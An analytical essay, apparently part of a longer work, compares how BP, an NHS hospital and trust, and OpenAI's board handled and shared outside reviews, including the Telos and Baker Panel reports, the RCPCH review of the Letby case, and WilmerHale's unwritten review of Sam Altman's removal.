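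BP released the review on 23 November, the day before Thanksgiving, together with the Telos report, which it had also treated as confidential. Lawyers for the victims already had both documents, and two newspapers had gone to court to make them public. A judge had recently ordered BP to release 15 employees' statements about the blast. BP's spokesman said that it was no longer productive to fight over documents the plaintiffs had already seen, and that the company wanted to get on with compensating people. He explained the release in terms of the litigation and did not say that BP's own staff ought to read the findings.

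The delay mattered most to the people who had lost their jobs. Gary Beevers, their union's regional director, said both reports showed that BP had treated the six unfairly. Stanley's team had described managers who tolerated rule-breaking across the whole refinery, which bears on whether an operator deserved dismissal for it, though the reports could not prove what any operator did on 23 March. Within two months of the explosion, BP had published the report that criticised these workers, but it held back the one that criticised their superiors until it was losing a court fight.

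More documents came out through the courts. Eva Rowe, whose parents both died in the explosion, told CBS News that she would not accept a settlement that kept everything she had learned confidential. She settled in November 2006 on terms that allowed the release of BP's documents.

### The Baker Panel

The first review of BP's safety that was both independent and public began at a government agency's request. On 17 August 2005, a week after the second summer incident, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel. The agency is not a regulator and could not compel them, but BP agreed the same day. The recommendation called for BP to fund the panel and give it full access to data, corporate records and employees. The resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former Secretary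 of State James Baker. Its 11 members included a union specialist in refinery safety and a former member of the Chemical Safety Board.

The panel's charter was to judge BP's safety culture and oversight at all five of its American refineries, but not to assign blame or determine the cause of the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board was already investigating the cause, drawing on 370 witnesses and more than 30,000 documents. BP could suggest factual corrections to the panel's draft, but the panel alone controlled the final text.

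The ban on assigning blame probably made publication easier, because no individual manager had to answer criticisms first. But it also meant that workers could not learn from the panel who had ignored which warning.

The panel also set confidentiality rules before it questioned anyone, which let it publish what staff said without exposing them. Its staff interviewed more than 700 people, including 324 hourly BP employees and 36 workers employed by contractors. Nobody from BP or the union sat in on the hourly interviews, and the interviewers promised not to tell BP what was said, but senior managers had a company lawyer beside them. A survey drew 7,451 anonymous responses, or 72% of the workforce, and the panel promised to publish no figures for groups of fewer than 15.

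The panel's engineers went over the facts with refinery staff at the end of each day and were to report any imminent danger at once, without waiting for the final report. They found one such danger, at the Whiting refinery in Indiana, where pressure had built up in a space next to several relief valves. The fault had appeared in quarterly logs for two years. BP corrected it quickly.

The Baker Panel's report was published in full, but readers could not check everything in it. BP withheld from the panel legally privileged documents, some emails and a small number of papers it called sensitive, though it often described the contents of the sensitive papers aloud. The report disclosed these refusals, which is similar to a redaction statement but covers material the auditors themselves never saw. Its endnotes cite only public sources, so an outsider cannot trace a finding back to the internal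 document behind it.

The panel found that BP merged safety data as it rose through the company, so the figures that formally reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed individual refineries. The panel did not settle whether executives failed to receive warning signs from particular sites or received them and failed to respond effectively. BP's directors relied on what management presented to them, and there was a "substantial gulf" between the company's picture of its process safety and the reality. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the safety reports sent to group executives and the board of directors did not mention Texas City's three major accidents of 2004.

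Communication from managers to workers was also poor. The panel found that BP had not established trust or effective communication between managers and the workforce at Texas City and two other refineries, although Texas City seemed to be improving. BP had a working example of both at its own Cherry Point refinery in Washington State.

The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually to the board on progress. It also recommended that the board report publicly on that progress and on how safely the refineries were running. The monitor would give directors a source of information about the refineries besides management. The recommendation did not require the board to publish the monitor's reports, so the public would still rely on the board's account. When the panel published its findings in January 2007, BP said it would carry out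 the recommendations.

### Would wider circulation have prevented the explosion?

The survey respondents were right about the danger, but it doesn't follow that 15 people died because too few others had read their answers.

More copies for refining executives would probably have changed little. They already had Hoffman's and Gower's slides and an internal review from March 2004, which found that business units across BP did not understand or control major hazards. At a meeting that September, BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk. A senior safety executive later said that the leadership had considered stepping in further at Texas City, but did not because injury rates had improved. Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and similar accidents, so they are a very poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. These executives lacked judgement more than information, and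 BP's own later inquiry seems to have taken a similar view. EHS Today's *BP Report* lists Hoffman, Gower and Parus among the four managers in the inquiry's top tier of accountability. BP restricted the circulation of the inquiry's report too, until a court ruling in 2007.

Giving the directors a full copy of the Telos report might have helped more. They had the power to reverse a budget cut or order an inspection, but the reports they received left out the accidents. The Telos report would at least have given them a reason to ask questions.

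The workers had reported the fear themselves, so they already knew the refinery was dangerous. From the findings, they would have learned how many colleagues agreed with them, that specialists found the level of worry extraordinary, and that the site's leaders had accepted all this in writing. A union representative could have used that to demand repairs, and an operator could have cited it when refusing a job. But these workers had already pointed out hazards and watched managers leave them in place.

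The Telos findings also had little to do with the equipment that failed. None of those that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists concerns the tower, the blowdown stack or the trailers. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of its start-ups. They did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records for it. This pattern was probably the most useful warning available, but sending reports to more people would not have revealed it, because nobody had written it down as a problem.

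The explosion came 61 days after the date on the Telos report. California later set a 60-day limit for sharing such assessments with refinery staff. Under that limit, the deadline would have been 22 March, the day before the explosion.

Two months was too little time to replace the blowdown stack with a flare, which needed design work and permits, but it was enough to move the trailers, repair the faulty level instruments or clear the area before a start-up. After the explosion, BP took less than two months to ban occupied trailers within 500 feet of such stacks. OSHA, the regulator, had put BP on an internal watch list after the fatal accident of September 2004, but its regional director told the Houston Chronicle that inspectors had not been back because they had issued the citation for that accident only three weeks earlier. Inspectors might have returned sooner if they had seen the Telos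 report. That is speculation, but it is easier to imagine than executives who had already seen the slides changing their minds.

The people in the trailers did not know that the unit was starting up. Pat Nickerson, who had worked at the refinery for 28 years, told CBS News that three or four hundred people attended a safety meeting on the morning of the explosion and that nobody mentioned the startup.

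## NHS reviews at the Countess of Chester and Velindre

The doctors who raised the concern at the Countess of Chester Hospital, in north-west England, received a redacted copy of the outside review. The redacted passages were about their allegation.

Between June 2015 and June 2016, an unusual number of babies died or suddenly collapsed on the newborn unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital. The unit's consultants (senior doctors) noticed that one nurse, Lucy Letby, was nearly always on shift at the time. In the summer of 2016, managers invited the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH), the professional body for children's doctors, to review the unit. The hospital did not contact the police until May 2017.

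Juries later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and the courts have refused her attempts to appeal. As of 15 September 2026, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal courts, was investigating whether there was a "real possibility" that her convictions would not be upheld, according to The Irish Times' *Lucy Letby report* (2026). The argument for showing the consultants what the reviewers had written about their evidence does not depend on whether the convictions stand.

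Most of what is known about the review comes from a public inquiry chaired by a senior judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall, who published her findings in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* in September 2026. The College, which had a reputation to defend, gave its own account in the *Written Closing Submission of The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health* (2025). It blames the hospital for a good deal but also concedes that the review should never have taken place.

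### A question the review could not answer

By 27 June 2016 executives were discussing whether to call the police. In one discussion, the medical director, Ian Harvey, and the head of legal services concluded that the hospital needed to involve the police. Harvey went to the College instead. He later told its reviewers that he wanted their review finished before any contact with the police, and that he had taken advice from a board member who was a retired senior police officer.

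In an invited review, a small team of fellow professionals and a lay member spends a day or two interviewing staff, then recommends improvements to how the service runs. The team cannot establish why a particular baby died, because that takes a specialist with time to go through the baby's notes. But the fourth item in the terms of reference asked the reviewers to identify common factors or failings that might explain the rise in deaths.

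Harvey expected the team to examine case notes, although he later accepted that the terms did not provide for it. Sue Eardley, who ran the College's review service, understood the fourth item differently. She thought Harvey wanted to assure himself and the board that nothing else explained the deaths before he dealt with the doctors' suspicion about the nurse. At the inquiry she accepted that an invited review could not have given that assurance either.

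The College seldom turned down a request at the time, and Eardley admitted that she had rushed this one. She drew up the terms without adequate advice from a senior doctor, though the College's handbook required it.

The team arrived on 1 September 2016. Three of the reviewers learned only that morning that the paediatricians suspected a crime. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *19 November 2024* (2024), a hearing transcript, the reviewers then interviewed Ravi Jayaram and Stephen Brearey, who led the unit's doctors from 2008 to 2020. The two men said that Letby's presence was the only consistent factor, and that babies had begun to collapse during the day after she moved to day shifts.

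At lunchtime the reviewers discussed how somebody might harm a baby on such a unit, and whether to abandon the visit. They carried on, and two of them interviewed Letby that afternoon. Some still defend the decision to continue, because the review allowed the hospital to discount understaffing, poor hygiene and incompetence as explanations. The College disagrees, and now thinks the reviewers should at least have told the hospital to call the local authority's designated officer, who handles allegations against people working with children. The reviewers did not recommend calling the officer or the police.

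### Who received which version

The reviewers told the hospital on 2 September that they could not decide whether the allegation was true. They recommended a detailed review of the case notes and an independent disciplinary investigation. From then on, what people at the hospital learned of the findings depended largely on Harvey.

| Date | Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 September 2016 | The hospital's executives | Spoken feedback, then a letter calling for an independent disciplinary investigation |
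| 19 September 2016 | A hospital committee | Harvey's statement that the College had revealed no "immediate concerns" |
| End of November 2016 | Harvey | The final report, in a full and a redacted version |
| 10 January 2017 | The board | An assurance that the hospital had investigated properly and that the allegations were "unsubstantiated" |
| 26 January 2017 | The consultants | A meeting about the review, before which none of them had seen the full version |
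| By 10 February 2017 | The consultants | The redacted version |

The full version was marked confidential, and the redacted one was for distribution. Eardley said the difference between them was the personnel issues concerning the nurse. She asked Harvey to let Brearey and Jayaram see the full version. He told her they had seen it, but he had shared only the redacted version with them.

The College therefore finished the report believing that the two doctors had read it. David Shortland, the doctor who led the review programme, completed the final quality check on 28 November 2016. Okunnu (2024), a College official, gives his comments in *Supplementary Witness Statement of Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health*. Shortland thought it "a good report", but said it felt a bit like "the Grantham situation", presumably a reference to Beverley Allitt, a nurse convicted of murdering four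 children at a Lincolnshire hospital in 1991. His only question was why the hospital had not involved the police, and nobody at the College passed it on to the hospital.

The babies' parents learned from the press about the review and the rise in deaths, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a law firm's summary of the final report.

### What the consultants could not check

In the full version, the reviewers wrote that the consultants' suspicions rested solely on "gut feeling". RCPCH now accepts that this was wrong. The doctors had compared the staff rota with each death and collapse, and the review team had their analysis before arriving. The lead reviewer, David Milligan, had also noticed that Letby was on shift for all but one of the unexpected deaths.

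A pattern in a rota is weak evidence of murder, and critics of the convictions have attacked the way prosecutors used it. But unlike a gut feeling, the pattern can be tested by asking how the doctors chose which collapses to count or who else was often on duty.

Only Brearey and Jayaram knew exactly what they had told the reviewers. They could have corrected the sentence in a few minutes, but they did not see it. Harvey, who did, told managers and fellow board members that "gut instinct" was all the doctors had.

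The redacted version the consultants saw also left out much of what the reviewers had concluded about the hospital's handling of the allegation. The reviewers thought managers had taken Letby off clinical work without any formal process, and wanted an independent investigation. A consultant who knew this could have asked at the January meeting when that investigation would start.

The consultants do not seem to have realised that their copy of the report had been redacted. On 10 February 2017 they wrote to the chief executive, Tony Chambers, that "the concerns we expressed to the reviewers are not included" in it. The full version did include the concerns, though the reviewers had described them badly. Okunnu infers from the letter that the doctors had only the redacted text. With a redaction statement from the College, they would have known what to ask for.

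From the redacted version alone, they could still tell that the main claim was misleading. In the same letter they pointed out that the College had reviewed the service and "did not identify a cause" for the rise in deaths.

Harvey forwarded the letter to Eardley on 14 February and asked for her comments. The College has found no written reply. This was a missed opportunity, because anyone who compared the letter with the full report could have seen that the doctors were working from a different document.

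### How managers used the review

The board minutes of 10 January 2017 record that "proper investigations had been undertaken". One of these was the case-note review that the College had recommended, which the hospital asked an outside paediatrician, Jane Hawdon, to carry out. She could not explain four of the deaths and recommended further investigation, as Moritz (2024) reported for the BBC from the inquiry.

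Sixteen days after the board meeting, executives met the consultants. Moritz reported that the executives told them about the College's review and said Letby would return to work on the unit. Most of the consultants got the impression that nothing suggested the deaths were suspicious.

Letby had meanwhile brought a formal grievance about her treatment, which the hospital upheld. Managers told the consultants to apologise to her, and Moritz describes a letter in which Harvey told them to enter mediation with her. The apology followed from the grievance, not the College's review, but the doctors had to decide how to respond without knowing that the College had recommended an investigation of their allegation or that it had misdescribed their evidence.

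Harvey has since withdrawn most of the hospital's claims about the review. Another Thirlwall Inquiry hearing transcript, *29 November 2024* (2024), records him agreeing that the review had not excluded the possibility that Letby had harmed babies. He also accepted that these investigations were not designed to find criminal activity, and that it was not acceptable to rely on them to call the allegations unsubstantiated.

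His concession matters whether or not the convictions stand, because a review that never tested an allegation cannot show whether it is true. It would have been accurate to tell the board that the College had not examined the allegation and thought somebody else should.

### The reasons for two versions

Harvey's explanation was that the full report raised personnel issues about Letby and that the RCPCH had told him not to disclose them. The RCPCH calls this implausible. It can find no email or recollection of such an instruction, and its contract with the hospital provided that everyone who contributed should see the full, unredacted review.

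The College did give Harvey some grounds for caution, since it had produced two versions of the report and marked one confidential. But he was worried about appearing to conceal something after the scandal at Morecambe Bay, where a hospital trust had kept an outside review of its maternity services from regulators. After the report was finished, he asked Eardley whether there was anything the College would not want published, or whether the second version was there only to protect the nurse and the hospital. She answered that it was only for their protection and that he could publish either version, but suggested speaking first to the staff concerned and to the hospital's personnel and information advisers.

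Okunnu does not date this exchange. If it came after the January meeting, Harvey's earlier reluctance is easier to understand, but caution doesn't explain why he told Eardley that the two doctors had already seen the report.

Eardley thought the College had to report the personnel issues to the hospital while protecting the people involved. The College has since concluded that there should never have been two versions, and that concern for the babies' safety should have outweighed the personnel issues. That conclusion probably goes too far, because publishing an untested accusation of murder against an identifiable nurse would have been grossly unfair to her. It was reasonable to give the public a version without the accusation, but it was a mistake to give the consultants the same version.

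The redactions hid very little from the doctors, who knew who the nurse was and had made the accusation themselves. Letby had a stronger claim to privacy over what she told the reviewers in her interview, and the College could have removed that without changing its account of the doctors' evidence.

Some of the hidden passages could also have helped her. Two of the reviewers thought the hospital had left her "in limbo", removed from her job without an investigation in which she could answer the allegation. Anyone who believes she is innocent has as much reason as the consultants to wish managers had acted on this in September 2016.

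Managers had some support for their scepticism. According to Private Eye, a magazine that has questioned the convictions, they have pointed to the favourable account of Letby that the review team heard. Nursing staff had strongly supported her, and the College thinks this influenced the decision to continue the review. Their support was a good reason to investigate fairly, but it had no bearing on whether the doctors could read the report.

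### Would the full version have brought in the police sooner?

Brearey has told the inquiry in writing that the police investigation could have begun sooner if the paediatricians had received the full report. The College disagrees, arguing that executives had been discussing since June 2016 whether to call the police, and held off even though the College had told them in the report that a misconduct investigation was needed.

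The College has an obvious interest in giving this answer, because the uncorrected error was its own. But its point about the executives is convincing, because Harvey had the full text and still did not call anyone.

The consultants, however, could have gone to the police or a regulator themselves. They could also have told the directors, before or soon after the January board meeting, that the "gut feeling" description was false and that the College wanted an investigation. This could plausibly have shortened the delay by at most about five months, from the end of November 2016 to May 2017.

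It would not have prevented any of the deaths that worried the consultants, all of which had happened by the end of June 2016. According to Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby's hospital could have prevented some baby deaths*, Thirlwall concluded that the hospital could have prevented three deaths and seven attacks by responding to warning signs in 2015, long before anyone considered inviting the College.

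### What the inquiry concluded

Channel 4 News reports that Thirlwall found neither the internal nor the external reviews addressed whether anyone had deliberately harmed the babies. A second law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, lists among the main lessons that outside reviews cannot replace a police referral when staff suspect deliberate harm. Thirlwall also found that managers' concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the delay.

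Letby's barrister, Mark McDonald, objects that the inquiry was wrong to assume her guilt. This is a serious objection to the findings about which deaths were preventable. It has much less force against the findings on the reviews, because those depend on what the College was asked to do and what managers said about it afterwards.

Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that Thirlwall criticised Harvey for trying to control the narrative and Chambers for putting a "spin" on events. Ham thinks the inquiry report pays too little attention to the board. This matters for the January meeting because directors who hear that an outside body has investigated an allegation can ask to see the page that reports the investigation.

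The main proposed remedy would make such reviews less important. In *Chapter 45*, the Thirlwall Inquiry recommends that NHS England issue a one-page protocol by 31 March 2027 for cases in which staff suspect a colleague of deliberate harm. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they didn't believe it or the person raising it was unsure. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement.

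Under such a protocol, Harvey could not have waited for the College before responding to the consultants' warning. The consultants would still have needed to read what an outsider wrote about them.

### Velindre: a dispute over what the review was

Velindre University NHS Trust runs cancer services in south-east Wales. In March 2026, a group calling itself Concerned Staff Velindre accused the trust of suppressing an independent review. *Whistleblowing group accuses NHS Trust of suppressing bullying report* (Shipton, 2026), published on the news site Nation.Cymru, includes statements from both sides.

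The group said the trust's executives had commissioned the review to examine the organisation's culture, attitudes and behaviour. The trust had then refused to share it openly with staff, citing "data protection" and the sensitivity of the contents. Staff interviewed for the review said they had clearly described bullying, harassment and an unsafe working culture. The group said the trust was now claiming that the report contained no such concerns.

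The group wanted the trust to release the report to staff and oversight bodies and to protect everyone who took part from retaliation. It also called for an outside investigation of the executives. Its members are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how many people they speak for, and nobody has tested their allegations in public.

The trust replied that there had been no review of its culture. It said it had reorganised the leadership of its cancer service between December 2024 and December 2025, and because some staff felt let down by the process, it had commissioned an independent exercise to listen to around 25 of those involved. Those people and the board had received feedback, and the trust would act on the lessons. It added that "no formal action has been required", and that much of the information in anonymous letters it had received since May 2025 was inaccurate.

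Only the group reported that the trust gave data protection as a reason; the trust's statement did not mention it. Data protection would be a good reason not to circulate the interviews, since 25 people from one service can probably recognise each other's stories.

The trust could still publish the list of lessons, edited if necessary. It could also publish the terms of reference, which are unlikely to contain personal information and would do much to settle whether it had commissioned a culture review or a listening exercise.

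The missing bullying complaints are harder to explain. The reviewers may have left them out because they had been asked only about the reorganisation, or they may have described them so generally that managers did not recognise them. The trust's account of the report, or the group's account of what the trust said, may also be wrong. The people interviewed could settle this quickly if they saw the relevant pages. At Chester the consultants mistakenly believed that a report had left out their concerns, because they had the wrong version. Nothing published suggests that Velindre has two versions, but its staff cannot check either.

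Velindre reported back to participants, which BP does not seem to have done for the hourly workers in its survey. The value of that feedback depends on its form, which the trust did not describe. The trust also did not make clear whether the independent reviewers concluded that no formal action was needed or whether it decided that itself after reading what they wrote. Staff would probably give more weight to the conclusion if it came from the reviewers.

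### How often colleges' reviews are shared

Medical royal colleges regularly review NHS services by invitation, and trusts rarely publish the results of their own accord, according to The Independent's *Previously secret report into scandal hospital reveals safety concerns dating back years*. The article covered another RCPCH review that had stayed out of public view. "Rarely" is a journalist's summary rather than a count, and a trust can still show an unpublished report to the staff who contributed.

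According to the same article, Bill Kirkup, who led the Morecambe Bay investigation, had recommended that trusts share these reviews openly and that the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, have a register of them. A register would be useful even if the reports stayed confidential, because inspectors can't ask for a report they don't know exists.

In 2016 the RCPCH's guide left the handling of a review's findings almost entirely to the hospital. The College expected a hospital to notify regulators promptly if a review raised concerns about safety or staffing, and reserved the right to report the findings itself. At Chester the College did not check whether Harvey had told anyone, and it did not go to a regulator. It now says that he should have sent the full version of the report promptly to NHS England, the Care Quality Commission and the local network of newborn units.

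Brearey complained to the College's president in February 2018. The College later commissioned the Crisp review, an outside audit of its own review service, and paused invited reviews between 2020 and 2023 while the audit was under way. The audit produced 86 recommendations. By early 2025 the College rated 56 as delivered and 16 as in progress. It rated the other 14 red, mostly because they depended on its long-term plans for the service.

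The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the colleges jointly, issued an updated framework for invited reviews in March 2022, and the College has adopted it. Before agreeing to a review, the College now spends up to ten weeks finding out why the hospital wants one. Since March 2023 its reviewers have had a written procedure for raising serious concerns, with guidance on when to stop a visit. Hospitals must also report what they have done about the recommendations, and by when.

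The College has made formal agreements with the relevant health bodies in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on when it will tell them about a review. As far as it knows, no other medical royal college has such agreements. It has also referred at least one organisation to a regulator after a review.

These changes should make it harder for a hospital to keep a review from its regulator, but they do less for the staff who contributed. The contract at Chester already gave every contributor the right to see the full report, but the consultants were not parties to it, and the College relied on Harvey to hand the report over, then took his word that he had. None of the 17 changes RCPCH lists to its review service requires the College itself to send the full draft to those doctors.

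## The law-firm review of OpenAI's leadership, 2023 to 2024

The lawyers who examined the removal of OpenAI's chief executive apparently never wrote a report. They briefed a committee of two directors, and OpenAI published a short summary on its website. The consultants at the Countess of Chester, by contrast, could read and object to a redacted copy of the report on their hospital.

The law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed conduct and trust. It did not test models or inspect safeguards, as a technical safety audit would have. But safety oversight was part of the dispute, and the people who had complained about the chief executive had a lot at stake in the result.

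### The complaints about Sam Altman

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

Much of the evidence came from two of Altman's senior colleagues, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever, who was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, described his part under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that another co-founder, Elon Musk, had brought against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had discussed Altman with three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and at least one of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of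 lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

One part of the memo, about safety, accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. In 2025 he still did not know whether the model had gone through the board, and he admitted that he had known only secondhand whether Altman wanted it to. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

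Toner, an AI safety researcher, testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said she was used to the board not being informed.

Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever, who had come to regret his part in the removal, lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed on.

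### How WilmerHale came to review it

The departing directors had demanded an investigation, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, a 2026 interview in The Verge with Farrow, who had investigated Altman for The New Yorker. A special committee of two new directors commissioned it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair and a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Taylor told staff in an update that OpenAI (2023) published that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin.

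Neither man had taken part in the removal, and the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. However, they had an incentive to leave Altman in place, because a finding that he had to leave would have reopened a crisis in which the company nearly lost most of its staff. This incentive is a reason to want to see the evidence, but it doesn't show that they steered the review.

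### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced the end of the review on 8 March 2024, three months after hiring WilmerHale. The firm examined the events around the removal, the management and governance issues brought to the old board, and other issues it identified itself. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews (OpenAI gave no exact number) with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others.

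According to the published findings, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The review found that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The decision did not arise from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of AI development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

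The committee recommended that the full board endorse Altman's return, and the board expressed full confidence in him and in Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman got his board seat back. The committee itself published the summary, without a statement from WilmerHale that it was fair or complete.

OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as telling reporters that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith". The summary does not contain those words, though it does state that the directors believed they were easing management problems. Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in the good-faith finding, but OpenAI disclosed it only on a press call.

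### Who heard the findings

Early coverage implied that there was a written report. OODAloop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, and The Japan Times (2024) attributed its account of the outcome to "a report based on a monthslong investigation". In its statement, OpenAI said only that WilmerHale had briefed the special committee "several times" on its progress and conclusions. Farrow said in 2026 that the firm had given its findings in oral briefings and put nothing in writing. He added that some people inside the company felt that things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented".

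Farrow is probably right, because his account fits OpenAI's wording and the 2024 articles seem to have used "report" loosely. The court record is consistent with his account but adds little support. Musk's lawyers attached five exhibits when they asked the judge to exclude evidence about the review: the resolutions for the board to adopt, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None of these is a report on the review, but a privileged report would be unlikely to appear among the exhibits even if one existed.

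| People | What they are known to have received |
|---|---|
| Taylor and Summers | Several briefings from WilmerHale |
| The other directors, including D'Angelo | The committee's recommendation. OpenAI did not specify whether the lawyers briefed them too. |
| Toner and McCauley | The published summary |
| Sutskever and Murati, both still at OpenAI | The published summary |
| Other staff and the public | The published summary |

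The people who complained may have learned more in private, but there is no public record of anyone briefing them. The best evidence is Sutskever's 2025 testimony. WilmerHale had interviewed him, though he could not remember the firm's name when he testified. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation, he answered that he was "too removed from those procedures". She did not ask whether anyone had told him the findings. His answer suggests that he hadn't heard what the lawyers concluded about his 52-page document, but it doesn't prove it.

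It is also unclear what protection witnesses had. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, passed on a secondhand claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. If the claim is true, Murati and others who still reported to Altman had a strong reason to be careful about what they said. Hourly workers at BP, by contrast, were promised that the Baker Panel's interviewers would not repeat what they said.

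### The exchange in The Economist

On 26 May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to remove Altman and cited what senior leaders had told them. They accused him of undermining the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

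Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They did not accept the former directors' account and pointed out that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review. They cited the scale of WilmerHale's work as evidence that it had been thorough. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that the board agreed AI needs effective regulation.

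Taylor and Summers claimed more for the review than the March summary had. They wrote that its findings rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. The summary had addressed only the old board's motive, which it said was not product safety. Whether safety gave the directors adequate grounds is a separate question. Directors who dismiss a chief executive for misleading them may not believe that any particular product is dangerous, but they may still think that nobody can oversee safety at a company whose chief executive misleads the board. Toner and McCauley were arguing something close to this.

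WilmerHale may have reached both conclusions. Taylor and Summers were in a position to know because they had heard the briefings, but Toner and McCauley had no text to check the conclusions against.

The summary also does not address the old board's central accusation, which concerned Altman's statements to his own directors. Its list of things that did not cause his removal includes OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not his statements to the board.

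Taylor and Summers were also at a disadvantage because they had no published findings to cite. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the company, wrote in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that he was not sure their article was in good faith, and they could have answered him easily with a page of findings.

### What the summary can support

Some of the published findings deserve a fair amount of trust, because WilmerHale could have objected if OpenAI had invented them. The findings in the old board's favour are especially credible, since the new board had little to gain from saying that its predecessors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their powers.

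Sutskever's testimony also supports the criticism of the board's process. He called it rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he never discussed with the directors whether anyone had talked to those people.

The summary is much weaker evidence that Altman had been honest with the board. "Did not mandate removal" means that the directors did not have to dismiss him. It leaves open whether they had good reason to, and according to the same sentence they were free to do so. The Japan Times reported that Altman was "cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired", which is accurate, but a hurried reader will remember only that he was cleared.

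Readers also can't tell which of the memo's claims the lawyers tested. The lawyers could presumably have asked Kwon what he had told Altman about the safety board, and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. Either answer would have been useful to Murati and Sutskever, and perhaps to Altman.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California limited what OpenAI could tell a jury about the review. Musk's lawyers wanted to exclude it as hearsay and unduly prejudicial, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. She granted part of their request. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself".

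Her reasoning applies equally well to a magazine article. The fact that a respected firm investigated is weak support for one side of an argument when the other side can't examine its findings. She did not criticise WilmerHale's work or decide whether OpenAI had been selective.

The jurors heard from the people involved instead. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict did not settle the old board's complaint, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and the defence argued partly that he had sued too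 late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### The case for keeping it unwritten

Boards like to hire law firms for this work because legal privilege can protect the firm's findings. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that publishing an internal investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. OpenAI had particular reason to worry that any written report would be sought in litigation, because Musk first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before the review ended. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

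Discretion is also fairer to the people accused. Sutskever's memo included second-hand claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. He had not checked these with Brockman or with the colleague who was the original source of the claim about Altman. A report that repeated these claims could have done lasting damage even if it rejected them.

These are good arguments for restricting who sees a report, but weaker ones for not writing it. Privilege can cover a lawyer's written report to a client as well as a conversation, so avoiding a written report mainly protects against a leak or a loss of privilege. Without a written report, the findings also depend on the memories of those who heard them. Summers left the board in November 2025. A director who joins now can ask Taylor what WilmerHale concluded, but has no report to read. BP's Telos report eventually became public because it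 existed on paper.

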